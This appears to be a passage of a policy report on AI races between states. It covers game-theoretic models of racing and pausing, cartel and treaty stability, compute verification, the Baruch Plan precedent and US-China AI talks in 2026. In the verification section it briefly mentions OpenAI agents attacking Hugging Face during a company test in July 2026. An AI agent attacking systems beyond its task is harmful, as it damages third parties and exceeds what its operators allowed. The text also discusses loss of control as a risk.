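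These comparisons assume that states replace the labs as the competitors, although companies are still racing within those states. The teams in the 2013 model also choose their precautions only once, whereas a government can wait, watch its rival and change its mind. Later models allow for some of this.

### The laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a risky technology. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a version now. A more powerful version improves that state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. As in the 2013 model, both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

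If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. But in the 2013 model with public information, a closer race is always more dangerous. If the later model is right, a policy meant to slow down a bitter rival could be more dangerous if it leaves the rival slightly behind than if it leaves it level or far behind.

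Making a technology safer can also increase the risk of disaster, because states may respond by using it more recklessly. In an invented example, two states use a weak version of a technology, which carries a 5% risk of disaster, and avoid a strong version, which carries a 30% risk. If researchers halve the strong version's risk to 15% and both states then consider it worth using, the total risk rises from 5% to 15%. Once both states were using the strong version, further safety improvements would reduce the risk.

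The model has only three levels of knowledge, and each state always knows which level the other has reached. The model also leaves out theft, sabotage and treaties. Where several equilibria are possible, the analysis focuses on the safest, so it describes how the race might go if the two governments coordinated well.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model two states, but they examine how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance increases the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. The race in the 2013 model is as decisive as possible, because the team with the highest score always wins. If luck, countermeasures or slow adoption can keep the leader from winning, the 2013 model's results may be too pessimistic. But Emery-Xu and colleagues model a military technology, while AI also brings in revenue long before anyone wins.

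### When is it rational to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. In their model a leading state and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. They based the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Four variables determine what the states do:

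- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 on the same scale.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes all).
- C is the cost of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.

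Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. The state should pause in these conditions, where exp is the exponential function:

1. If its rival pauses, C must be at least W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.
2. If its rival races, C must be at least 0.85W(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.

The next table gives the lowest C at which each state should pause when W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The figures were calculated for this comparison from the formulas, because Roussel and colleagues mostly present their results as graphs.

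| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's P | Leader, if rival pauses | Leader, if rival races | Laggard, if rival pauses | Laggard, if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Any | Any | 3.9 | 17.8 |

When the states are equal and C is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, each should pause regardless of what its rival does.

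A large lead makes only the leader cautious. If Δ is 0.3 and C is below 3.9, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 18% of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 3%, compared with 15% when both race. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead improves safety, but only if the laggard can do nothing except race. In reality it could steal the leader's model or attack its data centres.

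Uncertainty also favours a pause. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for two equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize helps too. If W is reduced to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

The 2013 model already allows disaster to be much worse than defeat, because its enmity can be low, although Roussel and colleagues present the possibility that C exceeds 1 as a departure from it. On the 2013 model's scale, enmity is W/(1 + C). A mutual pause between equal states is stable if enmity is below about 0.39, and if enmity is below about 0.10, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The newer model does differ in adding luck and in replacing a sliding scale of precautions with a yes-or-no choice.

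"Moratorium" is also too strong a word for what the model describes. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of disaster. This is closer to careful development than to a ban, and it assumes that more time would solve the problem of control. The model also assumes that someone always wins, so it leaves out the possibility that superintelligence is unattainable.

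Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the states in their model move only once, know how bad a disaster would be and have no internal politics. In reality, an American president facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

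They also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would do great harm. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order is weak evidence of a lasting change, because President Trump revoked it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think states must race often describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. The first number in each cell below is your country's payoff and the second is its rival's. This table and the next come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn that only the order of the payoffs matters.

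| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If your rival holds back, racing gives you 4 instead of 3. If your rival races, racing gives you 2 instead of 0. You therefore both race, although you would each have got 3 if you had both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the true payoffs look more like this:

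| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each may leave to chase a hare if he expects the other to leave. Here each state would rather hold back if its rival does, and races only if it expects its rival to race.

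They change the payoffs in three steps. First they reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing increases the risks of misaligned AI, misuse and war. Racing is still the better choice for each state, whatever its rival does. Next they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a state might fail to turn AGI into a decisive strategic advantage. Holding back is now as good as racing if the rival also holds back. Finally they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation.

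The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a state gains by racing when its rival does not. Someone can believe without contradiction that a mutual race would be a catastrophe and that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race is a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues summarise the paper as holding that a race maximises threats such as war between great powers and loss of control, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. The argument starts from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would bring dominance. A state that believes this about its own project should expect its rival to believe it too, and perhaps to attack before the project succeeds.

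Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a payoff table. A country that races might lose, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Older arms races also carried the first two dangers, but the third means that even the country that finishes first may not win. In response to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety, they point out that the US government would have to want to use it that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

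Roussel's paper, Rendall's paper and *Against racing to AGI* share a co-author, Dung, so their agreement does not count as three independent findings. Not everyone who models the problem chooses one side. Roussel and colleagues describe a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that combines the two games. It allows for returns that states earn along the way, and for different beliefs about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive.

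Racing could be rational even if everyone agreed that the game was a trust dilemma. With the payoffs in the second table, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If holding back alone were worth −5 instead of 0, because the rival would conquer it, the country would need to be more than 75% sure. These percentages depend on reading the payoffs as exact quantities, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not intend, but they show why a country that fears domination needs much more reassurance than one that fears only falling behind.

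### The case for racing anyway

Supporters of racing have a strong reply if the rival will race regardless. Most of the danger then exists already, and a state that holds back mainly increases its own chance of defeat. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with equal capabilities, σ at 0.1 and a rival certain to race, a state that pauses reduces the risk of disaster only from 15% to 12%, but its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. If both paused, the risk would be zero.

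Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and they do not say what a state should do against one that is. They add that a country's own conduct affects the chances. If the United States races, Chinese leaders have more reason to believe that they must. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's dominance, in which case even a country whose rival was racing might do better to hold back.

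Critics of a moratorium doubt that restraint would influence China enough. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is stronger evidence that a Chinese company wants to build superintelligence than that the Chinese government has decided to race. The argument is also against the United States stopping alone, whereas the trust dilemma concerns both countries stopping together.

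Another argument for speed is that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems when they can study them, and those systems may also help with the research. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety work too. It would also delay cures for diseases and other benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that advanced systems help safety research, but argue that a race leaves less time to use them. If racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers will have half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system has become too dangerous, which is of little use to a lab that can't stop. Better technical safety also would not prevent deliberate misuse or a preventive war. This reply to supporters of racing is convincing if safety research is limited by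 time, but a slower pace would help less if researchers are mainly waiting for better models to study.

### What should rivals know about each other?

In the 2013 model, teams that know more about capabilities usually take more risks. But a threat of sabotage such as MAIM only works if a government knows what its rival is building, and a government can hardly trust a treaty unless it can check that the other side is keeping it.

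Part of the conflict disappears with only two racers. When µ and enmity are both 1, states that already know their own capability face no extra danger from learning each other's. If enmity is lower, that knowledge makes the race safer. A government that runs or closely follows its country's AI projects will know a good deal about its own strength, so it only has to decide how much to reveal to its rival. Secrecy is still safer in the model when µ is high enough.

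Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that information about rivals' capabilities has two opposite effects. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut their precautions. Overall, public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races. Anyone who expects a small lead in AI to settle the contest therefore has reason to worry about openness.

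Ignorance can also lead a state to overestimate its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that such a state may put too much into capability, and they cite the race for the first atomic bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, but the German programme turned out to be far behind. If China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, better information could ease American fears.

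The 2013 model's warning is about knowledge of capabilities, not knowledge of whether a rival is keeping a promise. In principle, an inspector could confirm that a data centre was not being used for a forbidden training run without learning how good the other country's models were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise that many methods of checking could expose sensitive information, and think researchers need to find ones that detect cheating while revealing as little as possible.

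Rivals could also share safety methods. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want governments to give away solutions to misalignment. They cite the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that two states that had been holding back might start using dangerous systems once they seemed safer. Governments might therefore need to combine shared safety methods with limits on what either side may build.

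*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides do better by keeping the pact, so it needs no outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range.

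## Is it easier for a few states to stop racing than for many companies?

Two governments that want to stop racing have only each other to watch, while a lab has to worry about every competitor, including ones that do not exist yet. But no court can hold a government to its promise the way courts can with a company. The pact in *The IAEA Solution* avoids this problem because both sides do better by keeping it. Many agreements to slow down would be harder to keep, since a country that cheated might gain a great deal before anyone noticed.

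### What makes rivals cooperate?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make competing developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four concern what each side gains or loses. The table applies all five to companies and states. The definitions paraphrase the paper's, but the comparison is only a rough judgement.

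| Condition | Meaning | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the others to cooperate | Staff change jobs and know their competitors, but newcomers are strangers | Long suspicion, and leaders who may soon leave office |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | Fewer accidents, more public confidence | The same, and less risk of war |
| Low exposure | A side that cooperates alone loses little | Lost sales, at worst bankruptcy | Possibly domination by the rival |
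| Low advantage | A side that cheats gains little | A larger share of the market | Possibly a decisive strategic advantage |
| Shared downside | Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates | Accidents, then harsh regulation | Accidents or war |

Companies have less to lose than states if a rival wins, and less to gain by winning, because the law limits what the winner can do to the loser. In these respects, stopping is easier for companies. If OpenAI beat DeepMind, DeepMind's engineers would still have their homes and their votes. But this protection depends on the state remaining stronger than the winning company, and people who expect superintelligence to overpower armies may doubt that it would.

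Askell and colleagues also thought that some obstacles to cooperation were mistakes. People may believe that they can safely ignore the risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. They may also care too much about beating a rival and too little about how well they do themselves. Correcting these mistakes seemed especially important between countries with different languages and cultures. It would help less where a government rightly fears that the stronger side will dominate the weaker one, because that government has good reason to compare its own gains with its rival's.

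### More parties, more chances to cheat

Suppose ten companies agree to slow down, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all ten do so is only 60%. If two governments make the same agreement and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that both do so is 81%. In this invented example, the governments are less reliable than the companies, but their agreement is more likely to survive because there are only two of them.

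The economics of cartels offers another reason to prefer a small number of competitors. In a simple model, n labs agree on a common pace and share the market equally. If one of them secretly trains a better model, it takes the whole market for one period, then everyone races and profits disappear. If the market is worth 1 per period, and money in the next period is worth a fraction δ of money now, keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) to each lab and cheating is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. With δ at 0.8, it can hold among at most five labs.

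If the leading labs did agree to slow down, their agreement would also attract newcomers, because a start-up would have an opening to release a better model. The labs could not bind a company that had never signed, and American labs could not bind Chinese ones.

A legislature can bind every company in the country, including those not yet founded. A deal between two governments would rely on this power, because each would have to make its own companies comply. If the United States signed a treaty but Congress passed no law to implement it, American labs could legally keep racing.

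### Why lab leaders turned to governments

The heads of the labs have recognised these limits. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* begins with evaluators inside labs and ends with global agreements, so its steps move roughly from what a company can do on its own authority to what it cannot. Anthropic can invite an evaluator into its offices without asking anyone, but it would need protection from antitrust law to agree on a pace with OpenAI, and it cannot make promises on China's behalf.

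Amodei later proposed that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Evaluators in the lab could check this fairly easily. But a lab that produced two generations of models a year would spend four to six months of it waiting, which is a large part of the 12-to-24-month lead over China that his company wants. The lab could do other work in the meantime, so it would not lose all that time. Still, the delay helps explain why he also wants an international agreement.

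On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA reports that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than themselves, and that he urged researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If Meta's researchers alone took Wang's advice, the other labs would have one fewer competitor. A law like the one Ansari wants would stop all the American labs together, although the administration would probably object that China was still racing.

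### How soon must someone discover the cheating?

Two states can sometimes keep an agreement without a court to enforce it, if each knows that cheating will end it. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on how long cheating can go undetected. In an invented example, each state receives 3 per period while both keep the deal. A state that cheats receives 5 per period until its rival finds out, after which both race and receive 1 per period forever. Each period of delay makes a payoff worth 0.8 as much, because governments are impatient and the future is uncertain.

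1. Keeping the deal is worth 3 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.8² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15.
2. If the rival discovers the cheating after k periods, cheating is worth 25 − 20 × 0.8ᵏ. With k = 1 that is 9, and the longer the cheating stays secret, the closer it comes to 25.
3. The deal holds as long as cheating is worth no more than 15, which requires 0.8ᵏ to be at least one half.

After three periods 0.8ᵏ is 0.512, so the deal just holds. After four it is 0.41 and the deal fails.

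A decisive strategic advantage makes this much worse, because a state that wins outright no longer has to fear punishment. Shulman and Armstrong made this point about a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion. To include this in the example, suppose the cheating state has some chance of winning in each period before its rival finds out. If it wins, it keeps receiving 5 forever. The table shows the value of cheating, and a state does better by cheating whenever that value is above 15.

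| Rival finds out after | No chance of winning outright | 10% chance per period | 20% chance per period | 40% chance per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9.0 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 15.4 |
| 2 periods | 12.2 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| 3 periods | 14.8 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 22.8 |
| 4 periods | 16.8 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 23.9 |

If a cheating state has a 10% chance of winning in each period, inspectors have two periods to discover the cheating instead of three. If the chance is 20%, they have one, and at 40% even one period is too long. The table also understates the problem, because dominating the world would presumably be worth more than cheating on a treaty. People who disagree about whether AI can bring a decisive advantage will therefore also disagree about treaties, even if they trust the same inspectors.

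The result also depends on how much leaders care about the future. If a payoff one period later is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now, and nobody can win outright, the deal survives a delay of six periods. At 0.7 it survives only one. The lower figure may be closer for a president who expects to leave office soon, or a government that expects its successor to tear up the agreement. Trump, who has two years left in the White House, told Xi in November 2026 that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

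Courts can enforce an agreement that companies would otherwise break. If cheating takes four periods to discover and nobody can win outright, cheating is worth 1.8 more than keeping the agreement. A court could remove that gain by imposing a fine of 4.5 when the cheating is discovered. Governments can impose sanctions on each other, but a powerful country can retaliate with its own.

### What could inspectors check?

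Most verification proposals focus on computing power. Code is easy to hide, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make.

Inspectors could begin by counting advanced chips. Manufacturers would report every chip they made, owners would declare where each one was, and inspectors would visit to check that the numbers matched. This would partly answer James Miller's worry about fake AI programmes, because the real programme would also need chips, and these would be missing from the count.

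The count would never be perfect, but a small error might not matter much. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run that uses more than a million chip-months, meaning a million chips for one month or the equivalent. A government that hid 100,000 chips could reach this limit in ten months, while one that hid 10,000 would need more than eight years. But if better training methods let developers build the same model with a tenth of the computing power, 10,000 hidden chips could train it in ten months. The treaty's limit would have to fall as methods improved, and the two governments might disagree about how fast.

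Inspectors at a data centre could check the chips against the owner's declaration, and the electricity use against the work the owner claimed to be doing. They would still need to know what kind of work it was, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI agents that do research, and only some of these uses might break the agreement.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the data and code it had used. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat short parts of the training. A mismatch with the fingerprints would show that the developer's record was false. The inspectors could do much of this on secure computers at the site, so the weights would never leave it.

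*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, 2025) describes how such methods could work together in six largely independent layers. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Several mediocre layers can add up to a good system. If each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat in a given period, and they were fully independent, six layers would catch 88% of cheats and two would catch 51%. But in 2025 many of the devices either did not exist yet or had not been tested against a determined opponent.

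Even a complete system would leave gaps:

- Researchers can test new ideas on a few chips, so a treaty that limited large training runs would not stop the search for better methods.
- A government might already have copies of powerful model weights when it signed, and could use them without training anything.
- Developers might spread one run over many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor.

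Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about traditional arms control. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, published by RAND with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, they place AI in a "dead zone", where inspectors who saw enough to catch cheating would also see military and commercial secrets. Civilian and military AI are closely mixed and often identical, so checking one means looking into the other. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has a narrow range of uses and needs equipment that outsiders can recognise.

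Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI by using verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and members could exclude outsiders from valuable markets. The cartel could overcome some of the difficulty labs have in cooperating on their own, because member states could enforce the rules.

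But telling the two kinds of AI apart would not necessarily slow the race. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a company's test, and labelling them civilian would not have made them safer. A cartel would also strengthen the complaint that large labs want rules to keep small labs out.

Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, doubts that slowing down is desirable. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when each country is unsure what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, argues in the same collection that the speed of the competition is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners, and he wants baseline standards with verification. If uncertainty is the main problem, as Kreps believes, verification could reduce it without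 anyone going faster.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a treaty to stop such a race failed. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed that an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the raw materials to the plants that could make nuclear explosives. The authority would license safer activities and send inspectors anywhere. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

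Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country be able to veto it in the Security Council. In effect, he was trying to create the higher authority that states lack. The Soviet Union would not give up the veto, which protected it in a body where it had few friends. It also wanted the existing bombs destroyed before controls began. Ten members of the commission voted for the American plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

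Either order of inspection and disarmament would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check what the Soviet Union was doing. An AI treaty would face a similar problem if one country were ahead, because the leading country would want inspections before it slowed down, and the country behind would fear that a freeze would keep it behind permanently.

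Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from the episode for other technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They concluded that an extremely dangerous technology can win broad support for radical international control schemes, but that this support may be fragile or cynical, as when a government backs a proposal because it expects the other side to refuse. They also warned that secrecy can do harm, and that governments may muddle through rather than follow a grand strategy. The American government's willingness to propose so much is mildly encouraging for people who think an AI treaty is politically unimaginable, but the proposal was rejected, which shows how little making one may achieve.

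In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to more modest limits, capping the number of their missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite without entering the other's territory. A treaty that limited the number and size of AI data centres would resemble this agreement more than the Baruch Plan. But it would be easier to evade than the 1972 agreement because data centres, unlike missile launchers, have many uses.

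### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, but not to slow down. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. This was probably a small concession for both sides, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war.

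After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments stressed different things. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that they would "set up a protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) spoke more generally of a dialogue to promote the technology and improve its governance. Keeping models away from non-state actors was a sensible place to begin, because terrorists with a powerful model would threaten both countries.

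Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington did not at first issue a matching statement. It suggests that bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle than distrust, because so many agencies with overlapping responsibilities would have to take part.

The first round took place in September, during trade talks. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), used ordinary diplomatic language, calling the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)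 quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on communication in a military crisis.

The announcements did not specify which incidents a government would have to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two countries would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government can admit to an accident more easily than to an attack, so the channel seems better suited to accidents.

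Reporting an accident may also reveal what a lab was working on. The consultant Paul Triolo thought the channel would last only if the two sides protected sensitive information well enough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought cooperation was harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

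Each government decides what to report through an incident channel, so the channel does not verify anything. It could still help with verification later, because the technical staff who ran it would get to know each other, and a government that reported its accidents honestly would build some of the trust that a stricter agreement needs.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described a more ambitious agreement than Chinese sources did. He told CNBC the next day that people should take part in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. The Indian site Rediff (2026) also cites Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese Foreign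 Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems in its account.

Both accounts may be accurate. Xi could have accepted the principle in conversation without wanting to commit his army to it in writing. But each government can interpret an unwritten understanding as it likes. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two sides have not explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander might study each target for an hour or approve a thousand with one click, and observers outside the country would find it very hard to tell which.

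Trump's own remarks supported both cooperation and racing. At the White House on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026). Two months earlier, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI, and a leader who believes that has little reason to sign anything that could make him lose the race.

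Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with the AI competition, in which he said the United States must stay ahead. He is right that an army can keep people in command of its weapons while its country's labs race to build better models. But because the agreement leaves the labs free to race, it does little to reduce the danger that one of them will lose control of its AI.

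### New chip rules on the day of the summit

Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department filed a rule that widens the controls on advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from foreign data centres without owning the restricted chips. The rule requires an American licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China.

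National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' speed. By a rough calculation, that is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a tiny fraction of a large AI data centre. The rule also requires licences for exports to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, because officials fear that chips sent there will end up in China. It is not stricter in every respect, since it formally cancels a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI, including a control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The administration had already said it would not enforce the Biden-era rule.

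The controls will produce some of the information an inspectorate would need. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the operator will not disclose this, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign. Treaty inspectors could use similar records to find out who was renting enough computing power for a forbidden training run.

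Here, however, one country collects the information to hold the other back. The rule also gives Chinese companies another reason to use domestic chips, which American exporters cannot count. TechRadar reports that these companies are already ordering few H200s. Bessent believes they are trying to build their own supply, though he thinks they are many years behind. As they catch up, Washington will know less about how much computing power China has unless Beijing agrees to tell it.

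China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the summit. Beijing could again restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs, such as gallium and germanium. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet before then, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A dispute over chips could easily take up the time they might have spent on AI safety.

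*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the US and China had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had warned that strategic competition could overshadow the talks. They also complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the Americans to propose much of it.

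In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the American and Chinese governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, in addition to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had announced. Such an agreement would have to bind companies as well as governments. China already has pre-release rules for many chatbots, but the American review is voluntary, so the American government would probably need a new law to comply.
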